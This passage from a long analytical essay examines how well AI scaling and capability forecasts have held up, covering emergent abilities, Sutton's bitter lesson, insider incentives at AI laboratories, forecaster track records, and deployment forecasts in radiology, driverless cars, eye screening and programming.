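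Abilities may be more predictable than they look, however. Schaeffer and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, described earlier, showed that a strict scoring rule can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model's loss on every token is $\ell$. It gives each correct token a probability of $e^{-\ell}$, so the chance of getting the whole answer right is

$$P = e^{-10\ell}$$

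In this invented example, the loss halves with each larger model:

| Loss per token | Chance of one correct token | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

Someone who saw only the last column might say the ability emerged at the third model. According to Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, the experimenters could also produce apparent jumps in image models just by choosing a suitable measure.

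The strict rule is often the right one. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, so the user of a calculator really would see a jump. But a researcher who had measured the loss of the first three models could have predicted that jump by extending the trend and forecasting the scores of the last two.

Later evidence suggests that the choice of measure is only a partial explanation. Lourie, Hu and Cho found tasks on which scores got worse as the loss fell. A strict scoring rule can make steady improvement look sudden, but it can't make improvement look like a decline.

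OpenAI has shown that it is possible to forecast a model's abilities. Its engineers forecast GPT-4's loss and also how often the model would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. They registered the forecasts before training finished. They left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Most of the forecasts were accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. These forecasts were easier to make because smaller models could already solve some of the exercises, which gave the engineers a trend to extend. Forecasting is much harder when every existing model scores zero.

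### Adjustments that predict and adjustments that excuse

Imre Lakatos, who worked with Popper, thought scientists are often right to keep a theory after a failure. When Uranus strayed from the orbit astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory, they kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. They worked out where to look, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, they tried the same explanation, but they never found the planet they proposed.

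Lakatos therefore judged a research programme by its record over time. A programme is a central idea and the assumptions that scientists adjust around it. He called a programme progressive if its adjustments lead to predictions of new facts, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only explain away failures after the event.

Scaling looks progressive in its predictions about loss. Kaplan and McCandlish's curve could have bent soon after 2020, and OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 could have missed, but neither happened. Predictions about abilities have had some successes, including the HumanEval forecasts and Steinhardt's prediction that scaling would keep raising MMLU scores, and some misses, such as Gwern's expectation that scale would make image models robust.

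The turn to reasoning models in 2024 is harder to classify. When larger pretrained models disappointed, proponents adjusted their account to say that inference computation scales too. Large gains in mathematics followed, so the adjustment was more than an excuse. But Lakatos required predictions, and OpenAI's chart for o1 was not a forecast. The best reason to expect such gains in advance came from Merrill and Sabharwal's proofs about written intermediate steps, which do not rely on the bitter lesson.

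Other adjustments narrow the claim. Sutskever now says the age of scaling ran from 2020 to 2025 and expects another age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). This may be a fair account of the period, but someone who accepts it can no longer dismiss a failure reported in 2026 just by saying that models will get bigger.

### How the slogan works in practice

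In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Andrej Karpathy (2025) wrote that researchers on leading language models treat Sutton's essay as almost biblical. They routinely ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it will automatically benefit from added computation, and use the answer to guess whether it will work or is even worth pursuing. Sonya Huang, who interviewed Sutton for Sequoia Capital, told him it might be the phrase she hears most in her meetings.

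Neither of them described a particular project that somebody rejected for this reason, so we don't know how often the phrase settles an argument. It is sensible as a rough filter, because a laboratory can't try everything. But if people drop an idea because it sounds wrong by this standard, they will never find out whether it would have worked, and its absence from the list of successes will look like more support for the lesson.

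When a new model does well, people tend to credit the bitter lesson. In *Rich Sutton’s bitter lesson of AI*, Cook describes coming across the idea through two articles titled *GPT-4: The Bitterer Lesson* and *Grok 3: Another Win For The Bitter Lesson*. New methods don't count against the lesson either. In February 2026 a writer for Econlib concluded that scaling works but is not enough, because progress also needs better algorithms and human insight. A reader answered that calling for better learning algorithms was "in no way a refutation". The reader was right about what Sutton wrote, but if bigger models and better algorithms both confirm the lesson, only hand-coded knowledge outperforming them could count against it.

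People can disagree even about whether that has happened. Breunig, in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?*, offers the chess program Stockfish as a counterexample. Its rival Leela had learned chess by playing against itself on an enormous scale. The Stockfish team borrowed Leela's deep learning techniques, trained a network hundreds of times smaller, and put it inside their own efficient search program, which then beat Leela easily. Breunig sees a win for clever engineering over computation. A defender of Sutton can answer that Stockfish improved when a learned network took over from handwritten rules, that the developers later deleted those rules altogether, and that search is one of the two methods Sutton recommends. Both accounts are reasonable, because nobody had said beforehand how much human design a winner could contain.

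### Sutton's case against language models

In September 2025 Sutton disappointed many of his admirers by telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that language models exploit massive computation but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

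Sutton argued that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen if it acts. He said it has no goal in the outside world, so it gets no feedback on whether it said the right thing, and it stops learning when training ends. Patel objected that models had reached gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad and seemed to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton replied that mathematics is more like planning with known rules, whereas an agent has to discover how the physical world behaves.

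Patel also asked why developers could not start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton saw no reason in principle why this had to fail, but said that in practice it "has always turned out to be bad" because people get locked into the approach based on human knowledge. He is generalizing from past cases, as scaling proponents do, and his argument is weak for the same reason theirs is if the new case differs from the old ones. One of the old cases is also less clear than he suggests, because AlphaGo started from records of human games and still beat the best human players, although AlphaZero later did better without those records.

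Critics of language models welcomed the interview. Marcus said in *Game over for pure LLMs* that one could replace Sutton's name with his own in a summary of the interview and change nothing else. But Marcus had long thought Sutton's original essay overstated, and he acknowledged that he and Sutton agree more about the problems than the solutions. Sutton relies on reinforcement learning, while Marcus wants symbolic methods and innate constraints, which are close to what the essay warned against.

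Defenders of language models also accepted part of Sutton's view. Karpathy granted that people shape these models at every stage, but said they "practically" follow the bitter lesson compared with what came before. He argued that evolution prepares a zebra's brain so well that it can run within an hour of birth, and that pretraining on internet text, which he called "our crappy evolution", gives a network a comparable start. Trask added in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson* that learning everything from scratch would waste an extraordinary amount of computation. Patel expects language models to reach AGI first, but said in a follow-up on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the systems those models go on to build will almost certainly follow Sutton's vision.

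Much of this dispute is about whether training data count as built-in human knowledge. Rogers points out that a program can generate unlimited games of chess or Go, but people had to write the text that language models learn from. She concludes that scaling made the field more dependent on human knowledge. Reinforcement learning does not clearly end that dependence. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build training environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. One could count these environments as plentiful data for a general method, or as thousands of small pieces of hand-made knowledge.

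By 2026 Sutton was calling language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. They succeeded by using computation on a new scale, he said, but the finite supply of human text will eventually limit them. He may be right, but then their success and their later failure would both confirm his view. He had also told Patel that the lesson was only "an empirical observation about a particular period in history", which need not hold for the next 70 years. This modest claim gives little support to anyone who uses the lesson to predict what the next model will do.

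### Three predictions that could fail

Believers could make the lesson testable by agreeing in advance on a date and on what would count as a win. Each of the following three predictions would test a different part of it.

**By December 2028, a laboratory can forecast new abilities from scale alone.** To test this, a laboratory would choose ten tests on which its current model scores below 20%, then train a new model with ten times the computation but the same methods. Before training, it would publish a range for each test that it was 80% sure would contain the new model's score, and at least seven of the ranges would have to lie wholly above the current model's score. Four or fewer results inside the ranges would count heavily against the hard reading, because the chance of that would be less than 1% if the laboratory had judged its uncertainty well and the tests were independent.

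**By December 2030, general methods lead on most problems where specialised ones lead now.** A neutral panel would list 20 problems where today's best system depends on knowledge people built in for that problem. One candidate is lattice field theory, a kind of calculation in particle physics. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer as saying that ordinary deep learning is nearly hopeless there unless researchers build in the symmetries. The panel would define "general" before anyone competed, and record the human hours behind each entry to meet Brooks's objection. Four years is longer than many research projects, so it is a fair reading of Sutton's timescale. If specialised systems still led on more than half of the problems, the soft reading would have failed as a guide for planning research today.

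**By December 2032, the most capable general AI system has not been pretrained on human text.** This is a stricter version of a bet by the blogger Peike Li, who picks 2032 as the year when language-model pretraining will probably become a cautionary tale, like hand-coded grammars. Sutton should expect something similar, though he has not named a year. Karpathy's comparison with evolution suggests that pretraining will last. An earlier sign could come from Oak Lab, a company founded by Sutton and Javed, who hope to produce far better continual learning in "the next couple years". If by the end of 2028 they have a network that keeps learning from a single stream of experience without forgetting what it knew, and it outperforms a frozen model of the same size, Sutton's forecast will look much more likely.

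## Self-selection and financial stakes among insiders

Many people who forecast what scaling will achieve work for or own shares in the companies that build the models. They tend to be more confident than outsiders, and critics often attribute this to their financial stake. But these companies may also attract people who already believed in scaling, and their staff see results that outsiders haven't seen.

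### Telling the causes apart

How far to trust confident insiders depends on why they are confident. Outsiders should move towards the insiders' view if it rests on unpublished results, but give it less weight if it comes from owning shares. If believers join the laboratories while sceptics stay away, the insiders may still be right, but their agreement is weak evidence, because the laboratories would have filled with believers whether or not they were right.

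Some comparisons would help to separate these causes:

| Comparison | If believers join | If shares sway opinion | If unreleased results persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| New staff and similar people who never applied | New staff are already more confident | Little difference at first | Little difference at first |
| Staff with large and small shareholdings | No difference | Those with more shares are more confident | No difference |
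| Outsiders before and after seeing a company's data | No change | No change | More confident afterwards |

Staff who believe in the company are more likely to keep their shares, so a link between shareholding and confidence may not mean that owning shares makes people confident. A better test would compare people who joined just before and just after a jump in the company's value. They would have applied for similar reasons, but their shares would be worth very different amounts.

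There is good evidence of self-selection at Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of the company's early employees came from the AI safety community. Many were effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks. People rarely worry about catastrophe from a technology they expect to stall, so these recruits probably expected powerful AI before they had a financial stake in the company. Some individual careers fit the same pattern. Bowman criticised underclaiming while at New York University and later joined Anthropic. Amodei came to believe in scaling at Baidu, years before he helped found Anthropic.

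If owning shares were the main cause of insiders' confidence, people who leave should lose some of it. Nolan describes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic over safety in September 2026. On the day the company's shares began trading, he joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters who wanted a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI. He evidently still expects the technology to work. But people can keep their shares after they leave, and someone who quit because he thought the models had stopped improving would have no reason to protest, so we would be less likely to hear about him.

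### Researchers outside the laboratories

Academic researchers have been much less convinced that scaling is enough. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, and 480 people completed it. The published results cover the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years. Of these, 73% worked in academia and 22% in industry.

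Only 17% of respondents agreed, even weakly, that scaled-up versions of "established existing techniques", with the computation and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in the field. On average, respondents predicted that 47% would agree, which was the largest such error in the survey.

The statement rules out new techniques and covers nearly every problem, so even a proponent like de Freitas, who wanted better memory and new kinds of data as well as scale, could reasonably have disagreed with it. Someone could also reject it without being a pessimist. In the same survey, 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards AGI.

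Guesswork may account for some of the 47%. Respondents predicted by choosing one of five ranges, and a person with no idea would probably choose the middle one, 40% to 60%. But guesswork can't explain why they also underestimated support for the opposite view. Half of them thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems. A guess in the middle range would have been about right, but they underestimated the figure by at least 12 points. So respondents did think their colleagues were keener on scaling than they actually were.

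Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of scaling did not reflect what the field believed. Their survey opened in the month that de Freitas declared on Twitter that the game was over, and over a third of the respondents had heard about the survey through Twitter. Critics who say the whole field believes in scaling may be overestimating how common that belief is, as the respondents did.

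In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, 67% of them academics. In that survey, 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

Neither survey sampled the staff of the leading laboratories, so neither can show how insiders' views differ. On a related question, Michael and colleagues found that 82% of academics said private firms had too much influence over the field, compared with 58% of people in industry. Working for a company may make people think better of its influence, but people who dislike that influence may also choose to stay at universities.

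The samples are also biased. The 327 researchers were about 5% of those who qualified, and Americans were heavily overrepresented. University researchers also have less access to the largest models, so their doubts may partly reflect which models they have been able to try.

### Anthropic's staff and the American public

Anthropic has surveyed its own employees. For *The AI expectations gap* (2026), Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked staff and American adults mostly the same questions in August 2026. The samples were 1,334 staff from every department and 10,980 adults from an online panel, according to PyTorchKR's detailed Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The researchers weighted the adults' answers to match the population, but did not weight the staff's answers.

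Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. The question was about technical ability, whether or not anyone used it. Adults could also answer "don't know", and the researchers excluded those answers. Anthropic polled its own staff, and the respondents were roughly a quarter of the 5,000 or more people it employed by November.

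How strong would self-selection have to be to produce this gap by itself? Let $b$ be the share of believers in the population, and suppose that believers are $r$ times as likely as other people to end up working at the company. Their share of the staff will then be

$$\frac{rb}{rb + 1 - b}$$

If $b$ is 39%, $r$ has to be about 16 to give 91%. But the general public is a poor comparison for a company that hires mostly skilled professionals. If 60% (an invented figure) of the people who might work there already expected such a discovery, believers would need to be only about seven times as likely as others to join. That is plausible for a company that began by recruiting people worried about powerful AI.

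Sacher and colleagues found that staff and the public also report different experiences of AI. Among adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cuts the time a task takes to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of staff. On average, staff expected AI to be able to do the work that fills 75% of their working hours by 2030, while employed adults expected 28%. The researchers think the groups differ in their experience of what AI can do, not in their theory of how it affects the economy. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups.

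Experience is a plausible explanation, but the two groups also do different jobs. A programmer has better grounds than a nurse or a plumber for expecting AI to do most of the work.

The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, so the staff were not simply more impressed by AI in general. They differed in their expectations for the future, where optimism is harder to check. An employee with shares might well exaggerate what AI will do, but an employee who had tried an unreleased model would also expect more than the public does. Anthropic could learn a lot by asking staff in its next poll what they expected before they applied, how much of their wealth is in its shares, and which unreleased models they have used.

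Outside forecasters have given much later dates for a harder milestone. In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began regularly surveying experts and superforecasters about AI. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters earned that title by finishing a year of a forecasting tournament, sponsored by an American intelligence research agency, in the top 2%. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives their dates for AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

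The 2050 date isn't comparable with the staff's 2030 date because the questions are too different. Making one great discovery is a much lower bar than beating strong professionals at every office job, so a person could consistently expect the first by 2030 and the second by 2050.

### What the money might do

Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November 2026 gave insiders' shares a public price. Nolan reports that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day and closer to $1 trillion nine days later. At $1 trillion, the company was worth $200 million for each of its roughly 5,000 employees, although investors and founders own much of it. A hypothetical employee with shares worth $10 million at the first day's close would have lost over $4 million in those nine days.

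A stake like this gives employees an obvious reason to want other people to believe in scaling, but it is less clear that they gain by believing in it themselves. An employee who privately expected progress to stall would do best to sell as soon as the rules allowed, so an employee with a large stake has a strong reason to judge scaling's prospects accurately.

A personal stake can bias people's judgment. In 1995 Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues published an experiment, *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, in which volunteers read the file of a real lawsuit over a road accident. The experimenters randomly assigned each person the role of plaintiff or defendant and paid a bonus for accurately predicting what a judge would award. Plaintiffs still predicted larger awards than defendants did, and the gap was much larger when people learned their role before reading the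 file than after. Neither self-selection nor private information could have caused this gap, because the roles were random and everyone read the same file.

Stock analysts are a closer comparison. In 1998 Hsiou-wei Lin and Maureen McNichols compared analysts whose banks had managed a company's share offering with analysts at other banks. Analysts with the business tie gave the company better recommendations and forecast faster long-term growth, but their earnings forecasts were generally no higher. Companies report earnings regularly, so an analyst who inflates an earnings forecast will soon be shown to be wrong. If people at AI laboratories behave similarly, we should be more suspicious of their claims about the distant future than of their numerical forecasts for a date a few months away.

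Critics have stakes too. Marcus writes a newsletter with paying subscribers, and he and Davis argued in their book *Rebooting AI* that deep learning is not enough. Hooker's Adaption Labs and Sutton and Javed's Oak Lab will find it easier to raise money if investors doubt that larger language models are the answer. The success of plain scaling would also make much of a researcher's twenty years of work on linguistic structure look unnecessary. These stakes are tiny in dollars next to Anthropic's, but a researcher can care as much about reputation as about shares.

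A company can gain from high expectations of its future models when it is raising money, but also from a low estimate of its present model when it wants to release it. Early in 2026, Anthropic assessed the risks of its model Opus 4.6 and argued that the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher, so the risk of it automating research was very low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that this judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and they had all agreed, as many as one in six of their colleagues might have thought otherwise.

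### What insiders know

The best evidence that insiders know something important is that outsiders changed their forecasts after learning some of it. In November 2026 METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not be surprising. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, describe how this changed their forecasts of when a company would rather have AI researchers alone than a team of the world's best human ones. Before the estimate, even the forecaster who expected this soonest gave only a 50% chance that it would happen before 2029. Afterwards, all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

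If insiders' confidence came only from owning shares or from self-selection, Anthropic's data would have contained nothing to surprise outsiders. However, Lifland and colleagues were already much more bullish than most forecasters, and they had a reputation at stake because their group is known for a scenario called *AI 2027*. Showing the same data to people who had expected slow progress would be more informative. It is also too early to check the new forecasts, so we know that the data were persuasive but not whether they were a good guide.

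Insiders' first-hand experience can also mislead them about how much AI has changed their work. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that in March 2025 AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable as it would have been without AI. Their estimate for March 2026 was 2 times, and they expected 2.5 times in March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects this was because they had in mind earlier findings that people's sense of how much AI speeds them up can differ from the measured effect.

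### Experts and superforecasters

Whatever causes insiders' confidence, we can ask whether confident people have predicted AI well. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making predictions and trying to persuade one another. They stopped on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what later happened in AI:

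| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test on long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, as had the people in Steinhardt's contest, but the experts were less surprised. They gave the actual olympiad outcome 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did, so someone who had trusted the two groups equally should then favour the experts by nearly four to one. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives about 65 to one, but that is far too strong, because anyone who underestimated AI in general would have missed all four.

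The experts' advantage may have come from a tendency among specialists to be optimistic about technology in their own field, rather than from knowing more about AI. That optimism would help when progress is fast and hurt when it is slow. The tournament also asked about climate technology, where both groups expected too much and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Over all 38 questions that had come due, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a program that extended the existing trend.

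Superforecasters have a fine record on geopolitics, but their forecasts were worse than the experts' on all four AI outcomes. This is evidence against the idea that detached generalists have better judgement about AI than people close to the subject. Experts are not the same as insiders, though, so the results do not show how people with shares in AI companies would have done.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a more enthusiastic group. The 421 people who took part had mostly found the survey through a newsletter about AI or its account on X. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They made these predictions for the end of 2025:

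| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technological advances as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

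The enthusiasts' forecasts were too high on one of the four benchmarks, too low on two and almost exactly right on FrontierMath. They greatly overestimated public concern but underestimated revenue by nearly half. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Belief in rapid progress did not make forecasts noticeably less accurate over one year, though it might over ten.

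### Too optimistic about some things

Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. In October 2026, he reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He concluded that superforecasters and the public had been much too cautious and AI experts somewhat too cautious. Only company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. In his judgement, what they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

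That conclusion suits someone who had argued for short timelines, but Todd also published his own wrong predictions. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Almost everyone was too cautious about mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and in November Alpöge and Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who invests in AI, was one of the few people to correctly predict such progress, in a July 2025 forecast that Marcus called "pure fantasy".

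Insiders have done worse on other subjects. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions, five of which had come due by September 2026. It counts one success, the prediction of an olympiad gold medal, and four failures: Hinton's prediction about radiologists, Amodei's about code, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year.

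Five predictions are a very small sample, and a site that collects the loudest ones will find many that went too far. But the one that came true was about a test, and three of the four that failed were about how much of people's work AI would take over. Amodei and Altman, at least, seem to have been better at judging what their models would be able to do than how soon other people would use them for it. Revenue fits this pattern less well. By the end of 2025, customers were paying the laboratories nearly twice as much as the enthusiasts in Epoch AI's survey had expected, even though AI agents had not joined the workforce by the time Altman predicted.

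## When benchmark success was expected to become deployment

Insiders have often inferred from a system's success on a test that it would soon do the job the test resembles, and have named a date. Four well-known forecasts of this kind have passed their deadlines.

| Who and when | Words | What the forecast rested on | Deadline | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, November 2016 | "People should stop training radiologists now" | Neural networks' success at recognising images | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | The United States has more radiologists than in 2016 |
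| John Zimmer, president of Lyft, September 2016 | Driverless cars will provide "the majority of Lyft rides within 5 years" | Road tests | 2021 | Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021 |
| Elon Musk, April 2019 | "I feel very confident predicting autonomous robotaxis for Tesla next year" | Tesla's new chip and data from its customers' cars | 2020 | Tesla had none in 2020; its rival Waymo now has about 4,000 |
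| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | In three to six months, "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | Rising scores on programming tests | September 2025 | Roughly true at Anthropic by January 2026 |

### Radiology

On 24 November 2016, Hinton called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He then added "It might be ten years", a hedge that Inside Story includes but many people leave out when they quote him. The date comes from *Should I have become a radiologist?* by Kawthalkar, who was training as a radiologist at the time and ignored the remark. The ten-year deadline expired in November 2026, so we can now check both predictions.

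Gans, an economist who was there, distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton was an expert on AI but not on the training of radiologists.

The advice was bad. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports that the number of practising radiologists in the United States rose from 34,328 in 2010 to 38,306 in 2022, slightly faster than the population. Caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, and average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

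Hinton said that there were "plenty of radiologists already" and that hospitals should stop training new ones. If American hospitals had followed his advice, the last trainees would have finished in about 2021, because training takes at least five years. The country gains roughly 1,200 new radiologists a year, so it would now have about 6,000 fewer, a loss of nearly one in six.

His prediction about ability was more accurate. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most such models look for one condition in one type of image. About 60% deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for only a minority of scans.

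General-purpose chatbots can attempt any scan, but they still do worse than radiologists on difficult ones. CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reports scores of 51% for the model, 45% for trainees and 83% for qualified radiologists. In 2026 the laboratory released a 200-case version that also factors the confidence of each answer into the score. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best of 16 models scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. The laboratory deliberately chose hard cases, so the gap may be smaller on routine scans. Even so, after ten years AI was better than radiologists at detecting many specific conditions, but not at reading scans in general.

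When Hinton revised his forecast in 2025, he gave the familiar defence that he was just off on timing. But he also changed what he was predicting. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* quotes him as now expecting AI to make radiologists "a whole lot more efficient in addition to improving accuracy". A hospital that believed this new forecast would keep training radiologists.

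Some regulators have started to let AI work alone. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company Vara got European certification for software that can report normal breast scans in 32 countries without a radiologist looking at them. If hospitals use it widely, part of Hinton's original prediction will have come true, about ten years after he made it.

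### Driverless cars

Carmakers had no agreed benchmark for driverless cars. The closest measure was the average distance a test car drove before a person took over, which companies reported to California. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, reported about 11,000 miles for 2018. But companies chose where to test, and the average did not show how many takeovers had prevented a crash.

Companies nevertheless made specific forecasts. Ford said in August 2016 that it would have a "high-volume, fully autonomous" car in commercial service in 2021. In 2022 it closed Argo AI, the company it had been paying to develop the technology. Waymo and Jaguar announced in March 2018 that they would build up to 20,000 driverless cars in the first two years of production, potentially enough for a million trips a day. The cars were due to join Waymo's service from 2020.

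Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in October 2020, in the suburbs of Phoenix. The cars could therefore do the job on time in one place with wide roads and good weather. Waymo took much longer to expand. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) reports that it operated in 15 American metropolitan areas by October 2026, and *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) puts its fleet at about 4,000. If Waymo meets the 20,000-car target, it will reach the size it suggested in 2018 about five years late. Musk promised a million robotaxis for 2020, which is about 250 times Waymo's fleet today.

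Waymo's service is no longer a demonstration, though. It gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Nearly half the miles its cars drove had no passenger, which makes each ride more expensive to provide. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have been working and earning less since Waymo arrived. Waymo may not be the only cause, but a warning to drivers in 2016 about their jobs would look more reasonable now.

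### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetic retinopathy is an eye disease that can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early. In 2016 Google researchers reported that their AI detected it in photographs about as well as eye doctors did. Thailand had good reason to want such a system, because it had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, and patients could wait ten weeks for a result.

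Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses who used the system in 11 Thai clinics. It was over 90% accurate in the laboratory and could in principle give a result within ten minutes. But for safety, Google had designed it to reject poor-quality photographs, and it rejected more than a fifth of the photographs nurses took. MIT Technology Review reported in *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* that this was because nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with rejected photographs had to see a specialist on another day, even when the nurse could see nothing wrong. Slow internet connections caused further delays, with each image taking 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell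 short in real-life tests*.

An earlier test had used photographs from Thailand's own screening programme but did not reveal the problem. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) compared the system with people on 25,326 gradable images, leaving out any photograph too poor to judge. If a system rejects 20% of photographs and gets 90% of the rest right, it gives a correct answer for only 72% of all photographs, but its score on a benchmark that leaves out the rejected ones would still be 90%.

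The system's accuracy did carry over to the clinic when the photographs were good enough. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a trial of 7,651 Thai patients in which the system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease. Specialists checked every image as a precaution.

Google and its partners continued their work and had provided over one million screenings in India, Thailand and Australia by March 2026, according to *Google Research at The Check Up* (Hassidim and Chou, 2026). That is a real achievement, but it is small compared with the need. Thailand alone aims to screen 60% of its diabetic patients every year, or about 2.7 million people.

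### Programming

Amodei made his forecast about code at the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025. He added that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and how to design it, so he was not predicting that they would immediately lose their jobs.

On SWE-bench, a model has to fix a reported fault in real software, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. Dario Amodei told Lex Fridman in November 2024 that scores had risen from 3% to 50% in ten months and would probably reach 90% in another year. The best score a year later was 80.9%, about nine percentage points below his prediction.

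Amodei's forecast was less accurate for programming work itself. Anthropic's own code reached his figure a few months late, but other companies had much further to go. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-written code. They estimated that AI wrote about 30% of the Python functions that American programmers uploaded to GitHub at the end of 2024. That share would have had to triple in nine months to meet Amodei's deadline.

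Even when AI writes most of the code, programmers may not finish much sooner. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 tasks, and METR randomly assigned each one to allow or forbid AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

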